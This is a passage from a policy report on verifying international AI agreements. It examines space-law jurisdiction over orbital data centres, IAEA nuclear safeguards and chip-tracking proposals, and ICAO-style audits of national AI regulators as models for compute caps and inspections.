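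As the responsible state, B must ensure that the operator complies with the Outer Space Treaty, which does not limit how capable an AI model may be. However, Article III requires states to follow international law in general when they use space. If B had joined an AI treaty that capped training compute, the cap would therefore also apply in orbit, unless the AI treaty covered only national territory.

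Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage that its space object causes to another state or its people, and the Liability Convention of 1972 sets out the detailed rules. For damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, liability is absolute. If one of the satellites fell on a warehouse in C, B would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. If the satellite instead hit one of C's satellites, C would have to prove fault. If the satellite had been launched from A's territory, A would be liable too, and C could claim the full amount from either state.

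The best-known claim followed the 1978 crash of Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million. If two governments cannot settle a claim, either can call for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed that it will be.

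These rules would be much harder to apply to harm from Tern-4's answers. Suppose a criminal in C uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The Liability Convention counts a death as damage, but C would have to show that the space object caused it, even though the immediate cause was a person acting on the model's output. C would have a slightly better case if the model had been running on the satellite at the time. If the criminal had used a copy that A's company had put on servers on Earth, the satellite would have played no part in the attack. The convention's definition of damage covers death, injury, harm to health and loss of property, but probably not a leak of personal data.

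Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. B can therefore apply its own law to the satellite, demand the operator's records and order the operator to shut down the computers. A still has authority over its own company, and C can regulate anyone who sells access to Tern-4 within its borders, but neither has jurisdiction over the satellite itself.

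B has full authority over the satellite, and the operator has offices, staff and money on the ground, so JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) exaggerates when it calls such satellites "Legal Ghost Ships", beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit and geopolitics will follow* points out that orbital computing also depends on ground stations, launch sites and data centres on Earth, all on some state's territory. JURIST's point about the limits of cooperation is better, because no space treaty obliges B to enforce C's privacy law. A regulator in C that wanted records from the satellite would depend on B's goodwill or on its own power over the companies.

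Space law therefore covers the satellite, the company that operates it and the physical damage it causes, but not the model's abilities. Under these three articles, A, B and C would owe each other the same duties whether Tern-4 could design a pathogen or only translate text.

### Choosing a registry to choose the law

If the law of the state of registry governs a satellite, operators have a reason to register in whichever state's law suits them. Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London calls this "orbital regulatory arbitrage" in *The Cloud Above the Clouds* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres*, 2026). Ali argues that the drafters of Articles VI, VII and VIII of the Outer Space Treaty were thinking of physical activities carried out mainly by states. Orbital data centres strain all three articles because they move the storage and processing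 of data, which governments want to control, to a place where no state is sovereign. The choice of registry could then decide which law governs users' data, wherever they live.

An AI developer could use the same method to avoid limits on training. If A and C capped training compute and B did not, the operator could register its satellites with B and sell computing time to developers anywhere.

Satellite operators have less choice than shipowners about where to register, because only a launching state can register a satellite. But a state counts as a launching state if the satellite is launched from its territory, so a country with a launch site and few rules on AI could offer registration along with the launch. A developer's home state could still forbid it to train models on such a satellite, so the arrangement would work best for a developer willing to move its headquarters as well.

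Ali's main remedy is to require a genuine link between a satellite and the state that registers it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires a genuine link between a ship and its flag state, but it does not define the link, and shipowners still register much of the world's fleet in countries such as Panama and Liberia. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held, in a case about the tanker *Saiga*, that other states cannot refuse to recognise a ship's nationality on the grounds that the link is missing. A rule for satellites would need to define the link, for example by requiring the operator's headquarters or main control centre to be in the registering state, and set a consequence for registrations that failed to meet the definition.

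Such a definition would make the rule useful to an AI treaty, because the state with jurisdiction over the satellite would also be the state whose inspectors could enter the operator's offices. Without it, B might have full legal authority over the computers but nobody on its territory to question about them.

Ali also proposes a compensation fund that would cover more than physical damage. Depending on its terms, it might cover a data leak or even the attack on the hospital. Rules on conflicts of law would settle whether A's, B's or C's law applied to data processed in orbit. The remaining proposals cover re-entry safety, notice of overflight and the share of orbit that large constellations may occupy. All of these would make someone answerable for orbital computing, but none would limit the capabilities of models trained in orbit.

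### The telecommunication union and COPUOS

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN body with the most regular contact with satellite operators. A government that licenses a constellation sends the ITU the planned frequencies and orbits, and other governments can object if they expect interference. Once the states concerned have coordinated their plans, the ITU records the frequencies in an international register, and later users must take account of them. In 2019, ITU members added deadlines for large constellations to stop companies from reserving frequencies for satellites they never launch. Starmind's deadlines follow the same intervals, with a tenth of the satellites due two years after the first deadline, half after five years and all after seven.

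The ITU has little control over orbital computing, however. Filings to the ITU describe a satellite's radio signals and orbit, not what its computers do. The ITU's Radio Regulations also cover frequencies only up to 3,000 gigahertz, far below that of laser light, so they do not apply to the laser links that would be Starmind's main connection. An operator that depends on radio needs the ITU's procedures to protect its signals, but Starmind will use radio only as a backup, and the FCC has already denied it any claim to protection from interference.

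One country's regulator decided whether to allow Starmind, although every other country with satellites will have to steer around it. Gregory Radisic, a lawyer at Bond University's space law centre, told Newsweek that the ITU and COPUOS should both be involved, because "decisions with global consequences should not be made through domestic licensing alone".

COPUOS members had some earlier legal work to draw on. In April 2024 the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) set up a working group on the legal aspects of AI in space. It published a 267-page study that December. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* examines how existing rules, including European data protection law, export controls and telecommunications law, apply to AI in space, and recommends approaches to international governance. It also draws comparisons with genetics, autonomous weapons, aviation and shipping.

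The group presented its study to the head of the ITU's radiocommunication bureau in March 2025 and to the COPUOS legal subcommittee in May. In June COPUOS distributed the study to member states as a conference room paper. Neither a presentation nor a conference room paper commits the members to anything. The study also came out more than a year before SpaceX applied for a million satellites. COPUOS works by consensus, so it could not negotiate rules on orbital computing against the wishes of the United States. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the US FCC, announced the Starmind approval as a way to "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

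### Inspecting a computer in orbit

An AI treaty with a compute threshold would need a way to check how much computing each state was doing. This would be easier in one respect for data centres in orbit, because other states can track a satellite and photograph its solar panels, which limit how much computing it can do.

Suppose observers measure a satellite's solar panels at 75 metres by 4. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it would supply roughly 100 kilowatts. If the chips perform 10^12 operations per joule, the satellite could perform at most 10^17 FLOP per second. It would need about 32 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A thousand such satellites working together could reach it in under twelve days.

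This example assumes a panel width and a chip efficiency, and real satellites would lose time passing data to one another. Inspectors would also have to raise the estimate as chips improved. But they could make the estimate without anyone's permission, which is seldom possible for a data centre on the ground. Like a count of chips, the estimate gives only an upper limit. A thousand satellites would look much the same through a telescope whether they spent those twelve days training a frontier model or answering questions from the public.

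Checking how an AI data centre is being used would be harder in orbit than on the ground, because no inspector can visit. States would have to inspect the satellites before launch, in the factory or at the launch site. They could count the chips and seal in a device that recorded how much work the chips did. After launch, the operator could not replace the chips or move them to a secret site, as it might on Earth. But nobody could repair the device if it failed, or open the satellite to check whether the operator had interfered with it through software.

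An article in the National Law Review argues that governments must set limits on orbital AI before launch, because operators cannot easily update or override a satellite afterwards. This argument is more convincing for hardware than for software. A data centre is useful only if customers can keep sending it new work, so its operator must be able to load new programs after launch. An inspection before launch would show what hardware Tern-4's satellites contained, but not what the operator later ran on it.

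Orbital computing would make it easier to check how much hardware a state had but harder to check what the state was doing with it, and a treaty limiting capabilities would depend more on the latter. The treaty would also need B's cooperation, since only B could lawfully order the operator to hand over its records or stop a training run. If B refused, the other states could only put pressure on the companies and ground stations within their reach.

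The drafters of an AI treaty can at least make sure it applies in orbit. A treaty that covered only data centres on a state's territory would not cover Starmind. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers weapons in any place under a state's "jurisdiction or control", and Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the registering state "jurisdiction and control" over its satellites. An AI treaty that used the Convention's wording would cover those satellites from the start.

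## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for inspecting AI

States have accepted inspections of their nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whereas space law gives them no general right to look inside one another's satellites or data centres. The IAEA (2025) reported that it made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. It does this with a small staff. In 2022, it put its core group of regularly deployed inspectors at about 275.

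### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1957, the IAEA's statute tasked it with spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy and ensuring, as far as it could, that its help did not serve any military purpose. Early safeguards therefore applied to material and equipment that the agency had supplied or that states had placed under its supervision.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended inspection much further. The five parties that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may keep their weapons, although Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV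 recognises their right to civil nuclear energy and promises them help with it.

A country that turns inspectors away can lose its nuclear suppliers, which gives this bargain some force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that, under Article III, parties may supply nuclear material and the equipment for processing it only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards.

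According to Nuclear Engineering International, the five weapon states accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements that also let them withdraw material. An AI treaty with the same structure could exempt most data centres in the United States and China. That might be acceptable in a treaty meant to stop frontier AI from spreading to new countries. But a cap on capabilities would need inspectors in the United States and China above all, and the NPT is no precedent for that. New START, a bilateral treaty under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, is a closer precedent.

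### From a declaration to a finding

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A state that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the IAEA, lists its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility. It must now send the first design information as soon as it decides to build, whereas the older rule let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors compare the actual building with the submitted design, according to a tutorial from NTI.

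The next step is accounting. The operator measures what the plant holds, the state reports the figures, and the agency checks them with a subtraction:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg, it should have 380 kg left. If it measures only 377 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may be measurement error, because nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly, so the IAEA works out whether it is too large for that explanation. According to the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, the agency planned these checks to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion where it wanted high assurance and a 20 per cent chance where it accepted low assurance, with false alarms in at most 5 per cent of cases.

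Seals and cameras preserve this knowledge between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. During an inspection they also count items, take samples and compare the operator's records with the state's reports. They expect a cheating state to conceal what it has done, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary mentions methods such as using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant during the inspection.

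To decide how often to inspect, the agency needs to know how much missing material would matter and how quickly a state could use it. It calls the amount that would matter a significant quantity, which is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. How quickly a state could use the material depends on its form.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make weapon components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
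|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals come from the agency's 2001 glossary, and the agency may relax them for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared activity. Even the strictest goal allows more time for detection than a state would need to make weapon components from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal.

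The IAEA's significant quantities also partly reflect its budget. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, estimates that adopting 4 kg would require the IAEA, which is chronically short of funds, to inspect about twice as often. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty, since a lower compute threshold means more training runs to inspect.

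These steps check what a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the activities they were monitoring. The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must report more, including research that involves no nuclear material, and must let inspectors visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. If inspectors find no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. According to an EU statement to its board, the agency has drawn this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have the protocol in force.

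When the staff cannot resolve a problem, the director general reports it to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, so no single government can block the finding. It made such a finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. The board can also report the state to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto sanctions. The agency's own penalties are mostly limited to withdrawing its assistance and suspending a state's membership rights.

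### Krawec's study of 24 inspection tools

Arguments about an "IAEA for AI" usually concern the whole organisation, but Krawec (2026) studied the agency's individual tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, published in July. For each of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, she looked for a counterpart in the development of AI models and in computing hardware. She asked how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it needed cooperation between governments, who would be willing to set it up, and whether they could do so within about a year. The paper discusses three of the tools at length.

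She rated an AI version of the Open Source Information System highly. Twice a day, the original database collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags. An AI version could gather model announcements, patents and shipping records for chips. A research group could build it without asking any government or developer for permission.

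Voluntary reporting received a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly when only annual reports are required. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests adding known cases of misuse, participation in outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The companies would have to agree, though the prospect of stricter legislation might persuade them.

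Krawec gave a low rating to one tool, the physical inventory listing, which itemises all nuclear material at a site. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She thinks the idea is sound but not feasible in the short term, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

Her ratings describe how soon each tool could be introduced, and the tools that could come soonest would generally prove the least. A database of public information might miss an unannounced training run, and voluntary reports contain only what a company chooses to include. Of the three, only an inventory resembles the accounting on which nuclear safeguards depend. Data centre operators know what hardware they own, so the obstacle to an inventory is legal, and a treaty could supply the missing power to require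 one.

The three tools would also work better together, and Krawec recommends that AI inspectors compare information from separate sources, as the agency does. If the Norwegian data centre in the Tern-3 example declared 20,000 chips but customs records showed 30,000 delivered, inspectors would know to ask about the other 10,000.

Many of the agency's other tools depend on measuring nuclear material and are hard to transfer to AI. Inspectors can detect uranium enrichment from particles they wipe off a surface with a cloth, but training a model leaves no such residue. Krawec proposes research into using thermal and radar images to estimate a site's activity, but heat shows only that the chips are running.

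Like Hausenloy and Dennis, Krawec finds no formal standard for inspectors to apply to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds none. Its preferred rule would let a developer proceed only with an approved safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. It uses compute thresholds instead because researchers do not understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule.

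### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield describes how a body with the power to demand inventories might come about. Like the IAEA, his proposed International AI Agency would both promote the technology and guard against its dangers. It would develop in five phases from institutions that governments had already started to build.

In the first phase, national AI safety institutes would test new frontier models, which Belfield expected them to do in 2025. In the second, the institutes would share data, test models jointly and agree on testing methods. In the third, governments would use the international AI summits to agree on the precautions required at each level of risk, perhaps with a permanent secretariat. Monitoring would start in the fourth phase with easy checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and was following it. Remote checks on computing,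 using cryptography to keep the content secret, would come later. In the last phase, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering.

Belfield also answers the common objection that governments founded the IAEA after seeing the danger at Hiroshima, and have no comparable agreement about AI. He argues that the first phase would produce the missing evidence by testing whether models help people make biological or cyber weapons. But test results alone will not persuade a government to open its data centres to foreigners. Only willing states need to take part in the first three phases, but the fifth phase matters most in states that would rather refuse.

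His incentive is access to chips. The Secure Chips Agreement would copy Article III of the NPT by barring its members from exporting large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. It has four phases:

1. Each chip receives a unique identity and an entry in a register that follows it from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
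2. Companies keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder has to answer for it.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip might slow down or stop without a regularly renewed electronic permit, or refuse to join a large training run until several parties had approved it.
4. Members withhold the chips from states that stay outside the agency.

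One of the controls in the third phase would check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 km away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement also relies on tracking chips.

Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so it would not affect ordinary electronics. He concedes that it would encourage smuggling and efforts to train models with less computing power. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a new division between those allowed the technology and those denied it, as many states resent the NPT.

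China is a larger problem. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the hostility between the United States and China, American export controls on chips and the fear of espionage. Such an agency could harmonise rules among the allies, but it could not assure either the United States or China that the other was keeping to a limit. A register based on those six companies' reports would also miss chips that China designed and made for itself.

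### Iran and the loss of access

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what happened after inspectors or governments concluded that a state had broken the rules. It draws on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which contains case studies of five security agreements.

Iran began a secret nuclear programme around the end of the 1990s. After Iranian dissidents exposed it, the IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations, and under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil concludes that such agreements are sensitive to changes of leadership, even when the inspectors do their work well.

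Iran's case has become much worse since that article. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding of non-compliance, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60 per cent, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

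The IAEA aims to check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to verify it for a year and a half, and that in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the attack. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran responded, in a letter quoted by the IAEA (2026), that the attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards legally untenable.

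Inspectors had a precise figure for Iran's stockpile, but it went out of date once they lost access. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting unauthorised training or data centres by the access they require. Some, such as satellite imaging, need little or no access, while others need the suspected state's permission or depend on rules about hardware. An AI treaty that relied mainly on methods that need permission could fail as quickly as safeguards in Iran did. Governments might also hesitate to declare their data centres if they thought a rival would use the list to choose targets.

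### Chemical inspections in Syria and Russia

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger right of inspection on paper. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared sites, including private chemical plants. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and inspectors can arrive at that state's border with as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council vote against it. This reverses the consensus rule, because an accused state needs many allies to block an inspection. The inspected state can cover secret equipment and limit what the team sees, but it has to offer other ways to resolve the suspicion.

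Given twelve hours' notice of an inspection, an operator could stop a training run, erase records and send the model elsewhere, but it could not remove 100,000 chips and their power supply. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of finding an undeclared data centre, but would struggle to establish what a declared one had been doing unless tamper-proof devices had kept a log.

As of 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection. Accusing another government is a serious political act, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

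Syria joined the convention in 2013 but hid part of its arsenal and went on using chemical weapons. In April 2021 the member states voted to suspend its rights in the OPCW by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported. Russia and China voted against. The OPCW could act because it did not need consensus, but Russia's veto in the Security Council protected Syria from stronger measures.

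The suspension did not persuade President Assad to disclose the hidden weapons. A new government opened undeclared sites only after he fell in 2024, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets there. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights two months later, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The munitions had stayed hidden through more than a decade of Syrian membership, and an AI model would be far easier to hide than a bomb.

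In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and it imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but by November, when Wasil was writing, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. The United States and China would be no easier to discipline over AI than Russia has been over chemical weapons.

Wasil does not conclude that inspection is useless. Inspectors from a trusted body can establish facts that governments would otherwise dispute, as IAEA inspectors did in Iran in the 2000s. An AI agreement also would not need to be permanent. If it restrained dangerous projects for ten or thirty years, researchers would have that time to learn how to build advanced systems safely.

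Imperfect inspection can also deter. If each visit has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a violation, five independent visits have a combined chance of 67 per cent, and a government may not want to run that risk. The strength of the deterrent will depend on the penalty. Cutting off chip supplies would hurt a state that has to import chips more than one that makes its own. A government might also accept a penalty that came after it had finished training its model.

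### Chips, copies and company secrets

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Belfield notes that each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Inspectors can count chips one by one, which avoids the measurement errors that arise with a powder. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long.

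But a chip is not used up when it trains a model. An operator could spend a month on a forbidden training run and still have every chip in its rack when the inspectors arrived. The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would therefore have to account for both the number of chips and how long they run. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, while 10,000 would need more than nine months. A monthly inspection might only just catch the larger cluster during the run.

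The number would also change over time. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for uranium since 1980, because the physics of a bomb does not change. But if training methods became eight times as efficient, the larger cluster could produce an equally capable model in less than four days. Belfield acknowledges that such algorithmic advances, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for his institutions.

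The comparison with nuclear inspection no longer holds once a model has been trained. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kg short, which may show up in its accounts, but copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not show the theft. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Safeguards on AI would therefore have to focus on the period before and during training, and on protecting the weights afterwards. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

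Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspecting AI than trade secrets are. Companies run many of the nuclear and chemical plants that inspectors already visit, and their governments answer for them under the treaties. If a company exceeded an AI cap without its government's knowledge, the government would also have reason to help the inspectors. But inspections could expose trade secrets, and American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for that reason. An AI developer has more to fear, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. Belfield would have inspectors examine the monitoring devices but not the models, which would protect the weights but make verification depend entirely on the devices.

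The nuclear agency took decades to build a system like this. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for full inspections followed in the early 1970s, and the agency drew its first broader conclusion in 1999, 42 years after it opened. An AI agency founded in 2027 and moving at the same pace would have a model inspection agreement in the early 2040s and could not certify that a country had no hidden training runs until 2069.

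An AI inspection agency could perhaps move faster than the IAEA did, because it could copy the nuclear rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that workable methods exist for many kinds of agreement, and that research now would reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes may take decades to establish. He estimates that a new generation of frontier models arrives every one to two years. At the IAEA's pace, at least seven generations would appear before inspectors had a standard agreement to work from.

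## Civil aviation audits and a register of AI audits

To keep flying safe, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the government agencies that supervise airlines rather than the airlines themselves, and other states decide how to respond to the results. An AI body designed this way would not have to send foreign inspectors into a developer's data centre, which is the part of an "IAEA for AI" that governments are most likely to refuse.

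### Standards that states can opt out of

Negotiators from 52 governments settled ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in about a month at the end of 1944. The treaty assigns rule-making to a council, which now has 36 member states and adopts standards by a two-thirds majority. An adopted standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's 193 members register disapproval. A government that wants to block an adopted standard needs 96 others to object as well, whereas under a consensus rule it could block the standard alone.

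States accept this partly because they can opt out. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own practice. When ICAO amends a standard, states have sixty days to give this notice. ICAO then informs the other members. Filing a difference carries no penalty, but under Article 33 other states need not recognise a state's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if these fall below ICAO's minimum standards.

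Suppose an AI body required outside testing of every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and state A tested only those above 10^26. State A could file the difference and remain a member. Other governments would then know that A's models between the two figures might be untested, and could refuse to let their hospitals or power companies use them. A cap on capabilities would not work under this rule, because the states that most wanted to exceed the cap could file a difference.

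### How ICAO audits a regulator

ICAO launched its universal safety audits in 1999, 55 years after the convention. By the start of 2025, it had carried out audit activities in 187 states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic, according to ICAO. The United States, a leading aviation power, has accepted the same scrutiny as other states. ICAO audited its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and found no significant safety concerns, The Air Current reported.

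The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. The first five concern the system a state has set up, and the last three how the state uses it. Each element has a plausible counterpart for frontier AI.

| Critical element in aviation | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Basic aviation law | A law giving a regulator authority over frontier developers |
| Detailed operating regulations | Rules on testing, security and reporting above a compute threshold |
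| A civil aviation authority | An AI regulator with its own budget |
| Qualified technical staff | Evaluators who can test a frontier model |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | Test suites and secure computers to run them on |
| Licensing and certification | Approval of large training runs or releases |
| Surveillance of licence holders | Checks on models in use, including inside the company |
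| Resolution of safety problems | Power to make a developer repair or withdraw a model |

Auditors work through a standard set of questions and calculate a score called effective implementation:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 640 questions apply to a state and it satisfies 480 of them, it scores 75 per cent. Every question counts equally, so a missing manual lowers the score as much as a shortage of inspectors does. ICAO therefore has a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, which it declares when a state lets an airline, airport or other licence holder keep operating below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation.

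At the end of 2024 the average score was 67.71 per cent, according to a progress report by ICAO (2025). States did worst at resolving safety problems (57.14 per cent), followed by surveillance (63.07 per cent) and qualified staff (63.21 per cent). Governments evidently find it easier to pass aviation laws than to enforce them. AI regulators would probably have more trouble with staffing than aviation regulators do, because they would compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

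Between audits, ICAO can send a state a mandatory request for information. If the reply is late or incomplete, ICAO can record a finding against the state. It also makes follow-up visits to check whether a state has corrected earlier problems.

States can still delay an audit. From 2022 to 2024, ICAO completed 97 safety audit activities and postponed ten at states' request. In its separate security audit programme, states asked to postpone about 30 per cent of audits, and many requests came too late for ICAO to audit another country instead. Such delays would do more harm in AI, where models change much faster than aviation oversight does.

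### What ICAO publishes and how states use it

Anyone can look up a state's scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, an online viewer that compares them with the global average. ICAO shares the full technical details of a significant safety concern with all its member states. It posts significant concerns about aviation security only on a secure portal, because they might help an attacker.

This openness developed gradually. In 2007 governments could read one another's confidential audit reports online, but what the public could read varied by state, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). Of the 87 states in ICAO's public table, 70 had posted at least a one- or two-page summary, and the other 17 had agreed only to post excerpts from a later round of audits. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that by mid-2008 every member had agreed to publish its results from the current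 round, although some published only a one-page chart.

ICAO cannot ground an airline, so other states decide whether a bad audit has consequences. The FAA assesses foreign regulators against ICAO standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator does not meet them. The European Union has similar rules, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

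Thailand's aviation regulator reportedly met only 21 of 100 criteria in a January 2015 audit, and ICAO issued a formal safety concern after the regulator failed to fix the problems, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the FAA downgraded Thailand after its own review, which kept Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States until 2025.

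The pressure on Russia has been much weaker. It was one of six states with unresolved safety concerns at the end of 2024, along with Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia and Zimbabwe. But Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia had little more to lose from an adverse audit. Russian airlines can also rely on a large domestic market.

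### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would work much like the civil aviation system. The organization would set minimum standards for national regulation of AI and certify the countries that met them. Companies would deal with their own national regulator, as airlines do.

In one version of the standards, a certified country would require three kinds of licence:

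1. A licence for each model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 FLOP. The developer would describe the data, training method and hardware in advance, and the regulator would be able to check that the training really ran on that hardware.
2. A licence for companies that train such models, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules.
3. A licence for large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. They could not sell computing time to unlicensed developers and would have to account for every chip they bought.

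Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse to import any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to that country. The paper argues that trade law would generally permit this because world trade agreements make exceptions for safety and national security, as long as governments do not use them to disguise arbitrary discrimination.

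Sanctions usually suffer from a free-rider problem, in which each government hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one would lose its own certificate.

The design also protects trade secrets. National regulators would act as a "firewall" between the companies and the international body, whose staff would not need to see the most advanced models. Smaller countries that could not afford an expert regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them. The weakness is that other states would have to trust US and Chinese regulators to report honestly on their own companies. ICAO's auditors can at least ask to see an aviation regulator's inspection files, but an AI regulator might withhold its files for the same reasons the company would.

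Two statistics in the paper are meant to show that such regimes work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022.

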